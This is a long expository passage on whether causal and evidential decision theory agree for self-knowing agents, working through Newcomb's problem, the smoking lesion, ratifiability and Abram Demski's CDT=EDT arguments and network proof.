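# Whether causal and evidential decision theory converge for agents with logical uncertainty

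## What do the two theories say, and what does it mean for them to converge?

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are rival accounts of rational choice. Under both, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. CDT uses the probability that an outcome would come about if the agent made the action happen, while EDT uses the probability that the agent would give the outcome on learning that it had taken the action. The two probabilities are the same for most everyday choices, and the dispute has focused on unusual cases where they seem to differ. From 2017 on, a small group of researchers on the theory of artificial agents argued that the difference disappears for agents with enough knowledge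 of themselves.

### Conditioning and intervening

Write A for the agent's action, a for some particular action open to it, and U for the utility that results. The two theories then rate a by these quantities:

edt(a) = E(U | A = a)

cdt(a) = E(U | do(A = a))

E is the expected value, or the average weighted by probability. The first line is the conditional expectation of utility, given that the agent takes action a. The second is the causal expectation, where "do" means that an outside intervention sets the action to a.

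The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same distinction using decision tables, with actions as rows and states of the world as columns. The states must be independent of the actions. A student who uses "will pass" and "won't pass" as the columns might decide not to study because not studying is more pleasant in either column. This reasoning fails because studying changes the probability of passing. The resulting theory is EDT if independence means that the action carries no information about the state, and CDT if it means that the action has no influence on the state.

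A causal Bayesian network makes the contrast exact. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node, with an arrow from one node to another when the first directly influences the second. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any assignment of values to all the variables.

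In an example network, air pressure has one arrow to the needle of a barometer and another to the weather. Pressure is low on 30% of days. The needle points to "low" on 90% of those days and 10% of the others, and storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should put the chance of a storm at about 66%. This is conditioning, which keeps the whole network and reasons back from the needle to the pressure, then forward to the storm. Someone who pushes the needle to "low" with a finger is intervening, and should stay at 31%, the chance on any day. Intervening erases the arrow into the needle, fixes the needle at "low", and leaves every other probability table unchanged.

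The same operation on the action node separates the two theories. Let the action have one parent, X, which also affects the utility. Then, summing over the possible values x of X:

edt(a) = Σ P(X = x | A = a) · E(U | A = a, X = x)

cdt(a) = Σ P(X = x) · E(U | A = a, X = x)

The two theories differ only in the weight they give each value of X. EDT updates the probability of X on the action, and CDT does not.

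### Newcomb's problem

The standard case where the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has studied the agent and set out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

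| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box ("one-box") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes ("two-box") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Count each dollar as one unit of utility. For EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that the money is there, and two-boxing is equally strong evidence that it is not:

edt(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

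edt(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. CDT recommends taking both, because taking a box cannot change what is already inside it. If p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

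The EDT calculation implicitly assumes that 0.99 is the agent's own conditional probability at the moment of choice, given everything it knows. A predictor's track record with other people does not guarantee that. If the agent already knew what the predictor had based its prediction on, its choice might give it no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT would then also recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski, the main author of the convergence argument, recalls in *CDT=EDT?*, an overview of his posts, that one of his starting points was finding that EDT did not always behave as people claimed in problems like Newcomb's.

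### Actions of probability zero

EDT has a technical weakness that CDT does not share. By definition, the conditional probability of an outcome is a ratio:

P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)

If the agent is certain that it will not take a, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so edt(a) is undefined. For example, an agent sure that it will two-box cannot use this formula to work out what one-boxing would be evidence of. CDT can still evaluate the action, because the tables in a causal network have entries for every action, including those the agent will never take.

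The usual remedy is exploration, a term from machine learning. An exploring agent takes every action with at least some small probability ε (epsilon), perhaps one in a thousand, however bad the action looks, so every conditional expectation has a value. Exploration also lets an agent that repeatedly faces similar decisions learn from experience what tends to follow each action. However, the agent occasionally does something it thinks is a mistake.

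In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski (2019) looked back on the series and acknowledged that each of his arguments for convergence seemed to require actions to have non-zero probability, and that he had relied heavily on exploration to ensure this. He also mentioned another possible reason to assume non-zero probabilities, which is that it is implausible that an agent would know enough about what it will do, before it has decided, to rule out any action completely.

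### Logical uncertainty

That ground can hold even for a computer program with a full copy of its own source code. The code and the input together determine the output, so in principle the agent has all the information it needs to work out what it will do, but in practice it cannot always do so. If it ran the code to find out, it would have to simulate itself making this very decision, and the simulated agent would have to run a simulation of its own, and so on without end. Even where a shortcut exists, the computation may take longer than the time left to decide.

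The agent is then like someone who knows the definition of pi but has not computed its trillionth digit. The digit follows from the definition, but the person should still assign a probability of about one in ten to its being 7. Logical uncertainty is this uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. Standard probability theory does not allow it, because the theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it is certain of. Work on convergence has mostly relied on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities with further computation.

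Expected utility is not straightforward to calculate when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) observed in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They extended both theories to agents that alternate between acting and observing, and found two natural versions of EDT but only one of CDT. "EDT" is therefore ambiguous for a sequence of choices, though the basic definitions above are unambiguous for a single choice.

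Logical uncertainty matters to Newcomb's problem because a predictor may run a copy of the agent's program. The action and the prediction then both depend on one mathematical fact, the program's output. EDT needs no special treatment to handle this. The forum question *Is EDT correct?* points out that a model trained on past behaviour and then conditioned on an action will revise its beliefs about logical facts along with its other beliefs, and that preventing this would take odd design choices. Applying CDT, however, requires deciding what counts as a cause.

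Physical CDT counts only what an action physically causes. Logical CDT treats the agent as setting the output of its computation, and with it everything that depends on the same computation. Suppose that the predictor ran an exact copy of the agent yesterday and misreads the result one time in a hundred. Under physical CDT, today's action can't affect the copy, so two-boxing is still better by $1,000. Under logical CDT, setting the output to "one-box" fills the opaque box with probability 0.99, and setting it to "two-box" fills it with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT.

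### The convergence thesis

The convergence thesis, which the posts write as "CDT=EDT", is that the two theories coincide for agents of a certain kind. Roughly, the agent must predict its own choices well, give every action some probability, and make choices that still look best once it takes them into account (philosophers call this ratifiability).

"CDT" has a broad meaning in this thesis. In the discussion under Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* (2018), a reader raised the case of two copies of a deterministic agent, far apart and with the same information, each choosing an action. Their actions will match, though neither physically causes the other. Demski replied that he meant an improved CDT with some notion of logical causality, and that an agent should regard itself as controlling its perfect copy in that sense. He did not think anyone in his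 circle still took the purely physical version seriously. In *Dutch-Booking CDT* he went further, using "CDT" for any approach to counterfactual reasoning.

On this broad a reading of CDT, someone can always choose counterfactuals that match EDT, so it is trivial that the two theories can agree. The substantive thesis is that a rational agent's counterfactuals must match EDT. Physical CDT violates this requirement in the copying version of Newcomb's problem, so the thesis does not support philosophers who defend two-boxing there on the ground that the boxes are already filled.

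It is also not simply an argument for EDT. Demski notes that one can describe CDT as a special case of EDT, in which the action is independent of everything else the agent cares about. One can also describe EDT as a special case of CDT, in which every correlation that remains after the agent conditions on its knowledge is also a causal connection. He preferred the second description because it leaves open what the causal connections are and treats agreement with conditional probability as a test of them.

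The work began in mid-2017 around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Demski and Sam Eisenstat were among four new full-time researchers and that Jessica Taylor was leaving. On 16 August MIRI (2017) listed Demski's "Smoking Lesion Steelman" among its new research posts; the title refers to a thought experiment about a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. A sequel appeared in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Paul Christiano argued for EDT outright in 2018, and Taylor answered with a proposal for handling actions of probability zero. Eisenstat and Alex Appel worked on related results about agents that endorse their own future choices, while Caspar Oesterheld and Gerard Roth corresponded with Demski about bets against CDT. By January 2019 Demski had moved away from the thesis in its original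 form, but he published a revised version of his betting argument in October 2020.

### Equal values and equal recommendations

"CDT=EDT" can mean that the two theories assign the same value to an action, so that cdt(a) = edt(a), or that they recommend the same action. If the values match for every available action, the recommendations must match too, unless the theories break ties differently. If the values match for only some actions, the theories can still recommend different ones. They can also recommend the same action while assigning it different values.

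CDT and EDT can easily recommend the same act while assigning different values to the options. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 50.01% of the time, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to choose either way. CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, while EDT values them at $500,100 and $500,900. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes.

The opposite case is a stronger objection to the thesis. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that is sure it will two-box must give the opaque box a 1% chance of holding the million, so its causal and conditional expectations for two-boxing are both $11,000. An agent that is sure it will one-box gives the million a 99% chance, so both of its expectations for one-boxing are $990,000. Each agent's expectations agree about the action it takes, and each forecast is accurate.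 Yet the two-boxer follows CDT and usually leaves with $1,000, while the one-boxer follows EDT and usually leaves with a million. The theories disagree only about the value of the action that the agent does not take.

Demski (2018) writes in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* that the major caveat to his arguments is that they cover only actions an agent keeps taking, without limit, as it learns about its situation. Even if the arguments succeed completely for those actions, CDT and EDT could settle on entirely different behaviour in the long run. He thought their behaviour would also converge for some class of problems, but he offered that as an intuition.

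### The same problem for both theories

Comparing the two theories means little unless both are applied to the same description of the problem, and informal discussions of Newcomb's problem often use different ones. They may apply CDT to a causal network in which nothing connects the action with the prediction, but apply EDT to a table of probabilities in which the two match 99% of the time. No single network fits both descriptions. If nothing connects the two nodes, learning the action cannot change the probability of the prediction, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. A real 99% match requires a connection, such as a node for the agent's disposition with arrows to both the action and the prediction.

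Demski therefore made a shared network the first condition of his argument. In CDT, the network's arrows represent causes, while EDT uses only the probabilities that the network implies. He wrote that when the causal structure and the probabilities are incompatible, people are in effect giving the two theories different problems and then complaining that one does worse.

Demski saw ways to resist the condition. Agents with limited computing power have inconsistent beliefs, and these may include their beliefs about causes, so a partisan of either theory could say that the cases that matter are exactly those in which no single network fits. Demski set such problems aside because he did not think it made sense to judge a theory on an inconsistent problem. That rule is reasonable for comparing theories, but somewhat uncomfortable in a debate about logical uncertainty, which concerns imperfect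 reasoners. One could also deny that every decision has a sensible causal structure. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski conceded that his care over representation had amounted to insisting on Bayesian networks, and that another way of formalising decisions might give other results.

The two theories can disagree even when they use the same network. With the disposition node in place, CDT still cuts the arrow from disposition to action and recommends taking two boxes, while EDT reasons back along the arrow and recommends taking one. The formulas for edt(a) and cdt(a) differ only in that the first uses P(X = x | A = a) where the second uses P(X = x), so the theories can disagree only if the action gives the agent evidence about the action's own causes. An agent that already knows those causes learns nothing about them by acting, so its two expectations are equal.

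## How does knowing one's own decision change what the action is evidence of?

Few agents know all the causes of their own actions, but according to the tickle defence of EDT, a modest amount of self-knowledge is enough in the cases that matter. Philosophers developed this defence in answer to the smoking lesion, the best-known medical counterexample to EDT. Demski's series began with an attempt to repair that example.

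### The tickle defence

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Smokers have it with probability 0.9 and abstainers with probability 0.1. The risk of cancer is 0.8 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. Smoking is worth +1 and cancer −10.

For an agent that knows only these figures, the probability of cancer is 0.73 conditional on smoking (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.17 conditional on abstaining. Therefore:

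edt(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.73 = −6.3

edt(abstain) = −10 × 0.17 = −1.7

EDT recommends abstaining. CDT keeps the probability of the lesion at 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the risk of cancer stays at 0.45. Smoking is then worth −3.5 and abstaining −4.5, so CDT recommends smoking. Most people side with CDT because abstaining does not lower the risk of cancer.

The tickle defence starts from the natural assumption that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, which an agent can notice (the "tickle") before it decides. Suppose that the lesion affects the choice only through the urge, and that the probability of the lesion is 0.9 for people with the urge and 0.1 for people without it. The urge then screens off the lesion from the action, meaning that once the agent knows whether it has the urge, its choice provides no further information about the lesion.

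| What the agent has noticed | edt(smoke) | edt(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.3 | −1.7 |
| An urge to smoke | −6.3 | −7.3 |
| No urge to smoke | −0.7 | −1.7 |

In the last two rows, smoking is better by exactly 1, the value of smoking, and the causal expectations are the same as the conditional ones. For an agent with the urge, abstaining is not evidence of lacking the lesion, since people who have the urge but abstain probably still have the lesion.

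Ellery Eells developed the most thorough version of the defence in the 1980s, partly with Elliott Sober. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) sets out its three premises. The first is that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this. The second is that the agent is sufficiently aware of those beliefs and desires. The third is that if the agent sometimes fails to carry out its choices, the failures are symmetric. This version doesn't need a literal urge, because the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires serves the same purpose.

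The second premise is open to doubt. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Wolfgang Schwarz sees no good reason to think that a rational agent must know its own desires. Decision theory only requires the agent to choose what is best by its actual beliefs and desires, which it could do consistently without knowing what they are. In Schwarz's example, the agent believes that a gene causes both cancer and an irresistible desire to smoke, and it lacks the gene but does not know this. Abstaining would be strong evidence that it lacks the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining, though smoking would do no harm.

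Ahmed suggests that an agent that finds itself deciding to smoke thereby learns that it has the desire to smoke. Schwarz replies that smoking is still bad news if the agent is unsure whether it will smoke. He grants that smoking is no further bad news once the agent is certain that it will smoke, but by then the agent has already made up its mind and the conditional expectation of abstaining is undefined.

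### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey tried a different remedy in the second edition (1983) of *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT. Newcomb's problem and similar examples had convinced him that an agent should not always choose the action with the highest conditional expectation. He therefore also required a choice to be ratifiable, which means roughly that it still looks best to an agent that has finally decided on it.

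Jeffrey gave no formal definition. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argued that only one makes sense in a framework that distinguishes actions from states of the world outside the agent's influence. Let X stand for those states, and define the value of an action b on the supposition that the agent has chosen a:

r(b | a) = Σ P(X = x | A = a) · E(U | A = b, X = x)

The quantity r(b | a) is the causal expectation of b, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it had chosen a. The choice of a is ratifiable if r(a | a) is at least as high as r(b | a) for every alternative b. Since r(a | a) equals edt(a), the test updates on the chosen action as EDT does, then compares that action with the alternatives as CDT does.

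In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, if the agent has decided to one-box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and switching to two boxes is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If the agent has decided to two-box, two-boxing is worth $11,000 and switching to one box is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. In the smoking lesion problem, abstaining is not ratifiable (−1.7, against −0.7 for switching) and smoking is (−6.3, against −7.3 for switching). In both problems, requiring ratifiability leads an EDT agent to CDT's recommendation.

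It does so by relying partly on CDT. Skyrms points out that the definition can be applied only after judging which states lie outside the agent's influence, and that anyone who has made that judgement could calculate the causal expectations directly.

Skyrms also examined whether the two theories must agree once the agent has decided. They agree about the chosen action, because its probability is then 1, but the rejected actions have probability 0, so their conditional expectations are undefined. Skyrms therefore compared the rejected actions' causal expectations with the limits of their conditional expectations as the agent nears its decision.

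Skyrms found that causal and conditional expectations can differ even after an agent has settled on an action. In his example, a demon that the agent believes to be infallible has predicted whether it will take action 1 or action 2. If the prediction is correct, action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 2. If it is wrong, either action yields nothing. The conditional expectations are 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. But an agent that has settled on action 1 is sure that the demon predicted it, so its causal expectations are 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Both actions are ratifiable, since each has the higher causal expectation once the agent has settled on it. An agent can therefore settle on action 1 in accordance with CDT while EDT favours action 2. Skyrms allowed that a defender of convergence might argue that sufficiently rational agents would not have the starting beliefs in the example.

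Skyrms proved that if an agent knows it will maximise its causal expectation after its last piece of evidence, and knows exactly what it will choose for each possible piece, it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable action. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable action is two-boxing, so the agent must be certain that it will two-box. The theories then no longer conflict, but only because the agent gives one-boxing probability zero, which leaves edt(one-box) undefined.

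A rational choice may not have to be ratifiable. Schwarz describes a case based on one of Skyrms's. An agent can open one of two boxes and be sure of finding at least a dollar, but opening either box is evidence that the other holds more. It can instead open neither and receive one cent, and if a predictor foresaw this, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable choice, but it is clearly not the only rational one. Armendt likewise holds that a correct choice maximises the causal expectation, and that when this criterion conflicts with ratifiability, ratifiability is the flawed one.

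### When no single action is ratifiable

Some problems have no ratifiable action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match, and the opponent predicts the agent's choice correctly 90% of the time. If the agent decides on heads, the opponent probably shows heads too, so heads has an expected value of −0.8 and switching to tails has an expected value of +0.8. The same reasoning applies to tails, so whichever side the agent chooses, it then has reason to prefer the other.

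A mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, solves the problem if the opponent can predict the probabilities but not the result of the random draw. If the agent favours heads or tails, a skilled opponent will favour the same side, and the agent will do better with the other. At 50–50, the opponent has nothing to exploit and is equally likely to show either side. Heads and tails are then both worth 0, so the agent has no reason to change its probabilities.

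Game theorists use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such an equilibrium exists in general. The theorem applies because the set of best responses varies suitably with the probabilities, whereas a choice restricted to pure heads or pure tails must jump between them. Skyrms warned against taking the solution for granted, since randomising may lower the agent's utility and a predictor might foresee the result of the draw.

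Mixed equilibria also appear in a defence of CDT against a counterexample by Andy Egan. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. People without the lesion always hit. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and +10 without it, and refraining is worth 0. At first the causal expectation of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so CDT seems to recommend it. But two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth about −17. Refraining is not ratifiable either, because it is evidence that the agent lacks the lesion and would hit.

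Joyce (2011) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that Egan stops the calculation too early. CDT always requires an agent to evaluate actions by its current beliefs, but permits it to act only when those beliefs include all the freely available evidence about what its actions would cause. Acting on the first figure is like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at one's face-down card. When the agent notices that it favours shooting, it has evidence of the lesion and should favour shooting less. If it then leans towards refraining, it should favour shooting more. Deliberation settles only when the probability of the lesion is 0.25, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0.

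The equilibrium in this account is a state of belief in which the agent gives some probability to each action. Joyce does not require the agent to carry out a mixed strategy. Once in equilibrium, the agent may shoot, refrain or toss a coin, because all three have the same causal expectation. It may do so even if it knows it will regret the choice. Joyce rejects ratifiability as an additional requirement, arguing that the equilibrium expectations already account for everything relevant about future regret.

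At Joyce's equilibrium, CDT rates shooting and refraining equally, but EDT still recommends refraining. Joyce assumes that shooting remains some evidence of the lesion, so the probability of the lesion given shooting is above 0.25 and edt(shoot) is below zero. He thinks this disagreement shows EDT's real mistake, which is to evaluate each action from a different state of belief, as if the agent were already certain of taking it. The theories agree only if the action carries no information about the lesion beyond what the agent's probabilities for its own actions already provide.

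### The robots that do not know what they want

The first three posts in Demski's *CDT=EDT?* sequence work towards that condition. A "steelman" is the strongest version of a position one is inclined to reject, and in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* Demski looked for a version of the smoking lesion that would require CDT. He considered the usual version ill-posed because agents who follow EDT are not inclined to smoke, with or without the lesion, so the lesion can't make them more likely to smoke.

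Demski's version uses robots. Half are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10, and the other half value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and all robots value being destroyed at −100. Each robot calculates the value of its options with its real utility function, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to that function and cannot observe the calculation. A robot can therefore learn what it likes only from what it does, which blocks the tickle defence. Demski admitted that the design was bad, but thought it a reasonable model of one kind of human ignorance.

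Suppose the robots follow EDT and explore. If all smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would make destruction almost certain. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it would abstain. If smoke-lovers smoked only as often as the other robots, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover. Smoking would be worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining −50, so smoke-lovers would smoke. The two options are equally good when a robot that smokes is about 60% likely to be a smoke-lover, because smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke about 1.5 times as often as the other robots, or about 1.5% of the time if the exploration rate is 1%.

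The hunter destroys these smoke-lovers anyway, and they nearly always give up the 10 they could have gained by smoking, as CDT smoke-lovers would. Demski added that choosing a policy in advance would not help the EDT robots, since they had no earlier, more ignorant standpoint from which the problem looked different.

Johannes Treutlein replied in the comments with payoffs that reverse the result. In his version, smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy, −90 to a smoke-lover that will survive, and −100 to any other robot, while abstaining is worth 0. A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being destroyed, so it values smoking at −40 and abstains. One that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so it is certain to be destroyed if it smokes, which makes smoking worth +10. It therefore smokes and gets a better result than the CDT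 robot.

Treutlein traced both failures to the same inconsistency. The robot considers that it may not be a smoke-lover, yet it always counts a smoke-lover's utilities. Another commenter thought CDT was right to recommend abstaining in this version, because the stated information gives the robot no good reason to think it is a smoke-lover. On either view, the example depends heavily on the robot's unusual ignorance of whether it is a smoke-lover.

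Treutlein's case nevertheless persuaded Demski that CDT sometimes discards useful evidence. In a second post he gave a more ordinary example, a football fan who forgets which team they support but almost always picks the right merchandise on impulse. Suppose there are three teams, the right mug is worth +10, a wrong one is worth −10, and impulse purchases are right 90% of the time. An EDT agent values a purchase at +8. A CDT agent gives each mug a one-in-three chance of being right, values it at about −3.3, and buys nothing.

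Demski wanted a rule that would use the evidence a choice provides without treating it as influence. He proposed that the chosen action must have the highest causal expectation after the agent conditions on choosing it. In the original robot problem, a smoke-lover that conditions on smoking is nearly certain that it will be destroyed, but it still prefers smoking (−90) to abstaining (−100). If it conditions on abstaining, it again gains 10 by switching to smoking, so only smoking satisfies the rule. In the shop, every mug satisfies the rule, since picking a mug is evidence that it is the right one. Buying nothing also satisfies it, because the fan then has no evidence about which mug to pick. In Demski's examples, the rule always allowed the intended answer but sometimes allowed others too.

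In a third post he recognised that his rule was ratifiability in Skyrms's sense. He also saw that some problems have no ratifiable action, and adopted the usual solution of replacing single actions with mixed strategies. He credited Joyce with a useful way of thinking about this, in which the agent decides by forming probabilities for its actions and may then take any action with a nonzero probability.

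### A stronger tickle defence

Demski then applied the same self-knowledge to EDT. Suppose an EDT agent explores and knows in advance what it will do, except for the random draws. Because the agent explores, its conditional expectations are all defined. But because it already knows its strategy, its action is evidence only of how the draw came out.

In the smoking lesion, suppose the agent knows that it will smoke with probability 0.99 and abstain with probability 0.01, and let r be its probability for the lesion given that knowledge. The agent learns nothing more about the lesion from the outcome of the draw, so its probability is still r even if it abstains. The risk of cancer is therefore the same under both actions, and smoking is better by 1. The agent does not have to notice an urge, or even know how the lesion influences its decisions, as long as the influence works only through the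 strategy it has chosen. This also avoids Schwarz's dilemma, because the agent fully knows its own inclinations but is still unsure what it will do.

The same reasoning changes EDT's advice in more familiar cases. An EDT agent with this knowledge two-boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee its strategy but not its random draws. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent also defects against a copy of itself in this game if the copy makes separate random draws.

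Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to bring EDT into line with CDT, and supporters of CDT later used it to answer counterexamples such as Egan's. Demski observed that a supporter of EDT can use it too, as a very strong form of the tickle defence. Critics usually object that EDT confuses evidence with influence, but an agent that knows its own strategy has little misleading evidence left to mistake for influence. However, EDT then loses its large winnings in many versions of Newcomb's problem, which for some of its supporters were the main reason to accept it.

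The argument fails if someone can also predict the random draws, as in Death in Damascus, where the theories still disagree. For such cases Demski suggested a "law of logical causality", which restricts what an agent may treat as outside its influence. He described the whole argument as far from watertight, and later proved part of it using causal networks.

### Slips between decision and action

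Knowing one's decision helps only if the decision accounts for the action. Bas van Fraassen raised this difficulty with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which Armendt uses against Eells. Two very similar prisoners may each choose one action and accidentally perform the other, and their tendencies to slip are highly correlated. However well a prisoner knows their own beliefs and desires, their behaviour is still evidence about how the other will behave. EDT may then recommend cooperating where CDT recommends defecting.

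The smoking lesion can have the same feature. Suppose an agent has firmly decided to abstain, still gives the lesion a probability of 0.5, and knows that people who decide to abstain smoke anyway with probability 0.1 if they have the lesion and 0.01 if they don't. The probability of the lesion is then about 0.91 conditional on smoking and 0.48 conditional on abstaining. The conditional expectations are about −6.4 for smoking and −4.3 for abstaining, while the causal expectations are still −3.5 and −4.5. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends abstaining and causal decision theory recommends smoking, even though the agent is certain of its decision.

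Eells needed his third premise to exclude such cases. Armendt gives a precise sufficient condition, which he calls symmetric fallibility. In each relevant state of the world, the agent must be as likely to choose to smoke and then abstain as to choose to abstain and then smoke. He also derives a weaker condition that any successful version of the premise must meet if the choice itself carries no information about the state. Under this condition, the net tendency to slip towards an action must be the same in every state. Ordinary exploration satisfies the weaker condition because the lesion does not affect a random draw, but a lesion that makes the agent's hand reach for a cigarette violates it.

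Eells and Sober replied that an agent should believe that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome. If the agent thought that its action would match the correlation however it deliberated, the standards of rational choice would not apply to it. They added that these standards apply by degrees, and that EDT gives wrong answers only to the extent that the standards do not apply. Armendt accepts the point for the extreme case in which deliberation makes no difference. But a prisoner who slips one time in ten still has a decision to make. Even if the standards apply by degrees, EDT gives wrong answers in problems where they apply to a considerable degree.

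Ahmed replies by redescribing the options. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports his argument that an agent whose lesion interferes with its behaviour is choosing whether to try to smoke. Trying to smoke is not evidence of the lesion, even if smoking is. Schwarz agrees with this, though he doubts the rest of the defence. In the example above, if trying to smoke always succeeds, both theories value it at −3.5 and trying to abstain at about −4.4, so both recommend trying to smoke.

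This is the better reply, since an agent can control its attempts but not its slips. It also narrows the claim to agreement about decisions. If a is the physical action, a slip that depends on the lesion can still make cdt(a) differ from edt(a). Skyrms noted that there is ample room for this kind of correlation when an agent's final probability for its chosen action is below 1. That is always true of Demski's agents, because exploration keeps every probability below 1. For them, cdt(a) equals edt(a) only if nothing except the chosen strategy influences which action occurs.

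## Under what assumptions can the equality be proved?

By November 2017, Demski had proved a theorem about causal Bayesian networks in which a CDT agent and an EDT agent face the same problem. If both agents explore and know their own mixed strategies, and nothing else influences their actions, the same strategies are stable for both. Demski left logical uncertainty out of the proof because the case without it was much easier to analyse.

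### The network and the proof

The network has nodes for the action, A, and the utility, U, as before. It also has a decision node, D, whose value is the mixed strategy that the agent selects. If the strategy d gives one-boxing a probability of 0.95, the agent one-boxes with that probability whenever D = d. X stands for hidden causes, such as a lesion or a disposition that a predictor has studied. Arrows run from X to D, from D to A, and from A to U. X may also affect U by other routes, but it has no direct arrow to A.

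The theorem has four assumptions:

- Compatibility: both theories use this one network, so the causal structure fits the probabilities.
- Exploration: the agent takes every action with at least some minimum probability ε.
- Ratifiability: when the agent evaluates its actions, it already knows which mixed strategy it has selected.
- Implementability: D is the only parent of A.

Each agent must also maximise expected utility. Its strategy may give an action more than the minimum probability only if no other action has a higher expected utility given D = d. Such a strategy is consistent, because knowing it gives the agent no reason to change it.

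For an agent that knows its strategy is d, the two expectations are:

edt(a) = Σ P(X = x | A = a, D = d) · E(U | A = a, X = x, D = d)

cdt(a) = Σ P(X = x | D = d) · E(U | A = a, X = x, D = d)

Only the weights differ. Bayes' rule expands the weight in the first line:

P(X = x | A = a, D = d) = P(X = x | D = d) · P(A = a | X = x, D = d) / P(A = a | D = d)

By implementability, the probability of an action depends only on the strategy. P(A = a | X = x, D = d) and the denominator therefore both equal d(a), the probability that d gives to a. Exploration ensures that d(a) is not zero, so the two cancel and leave P(X = x | D = d), which is the weight in the second line. D thus screens off the action from its hidden causes. The same cancellation works for anything else that the action does not influence, such as a predictor's guess based on d. The two expectations are then equal for every action,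 so the same strategies are consistent under both theories.

The theorem proves that CDT and EDT agents assign equal values to actions if they know they have the same strategy. Its conclusion about what the theories recommend is weaker, because a problem may have several consistent strategies. Suppose that the demon in Skyrms's example sees only which action the agent's strategy favours, and that the agent takes the other action 5% of the time. If the strategy favours action 1, that action is worth 1 and action 2 is worth nothing. If it favours action 2, that action is worth 2 and action 1 is worth nothing. Both strategies are consistent under both theories, so a CDT agent could settle on one and an EDT agent on the other.

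Only EDT needs the exploration assumption. Demski suspected that a weaker assumption would be enough, because the cancellation only requires each probability to be positive, however small.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds a similar node to the smoking lesion problem, representing the decision theory that the agent follows. The lesion has no arrow to that node or to the agent's subjective model of the problem, so it cannot influence what an agent following EDT or CDT does. Demski's theorem does allow such an influence, provided that it works through D.

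The network also restricts what an agent can doubt. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski noted that observations enter the network as parents of the agent's beliefs, and that the agent conditions on them as true. An agent that sees a full box therefore cannot wonder whether it is inside a predictor's simulation, where the box may not be real. Demski thought there was probably a way to fix this within Bayesian networks, but he came to prefer a framework that represents the doubt directly.

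### A predictor that sees only the lean

A version of Newcomb's problem illustrates the theorem. The predictor fills the opaque box if the agent's strategy favors one-boxing and leaves it empty if it favors two-boxing. A random draw, which the predictor cannot foresee, makes the agent choose the option its strategy disfavors 5% of the time.

If the agent thinks a one-boxing lean and a two-boxing lean are equally likely, one-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing lean. The probability that the box is full is 0.95 given one-boxing and 0.05 given two-boxing. An agent that knows its lean already knows whether the box is full.

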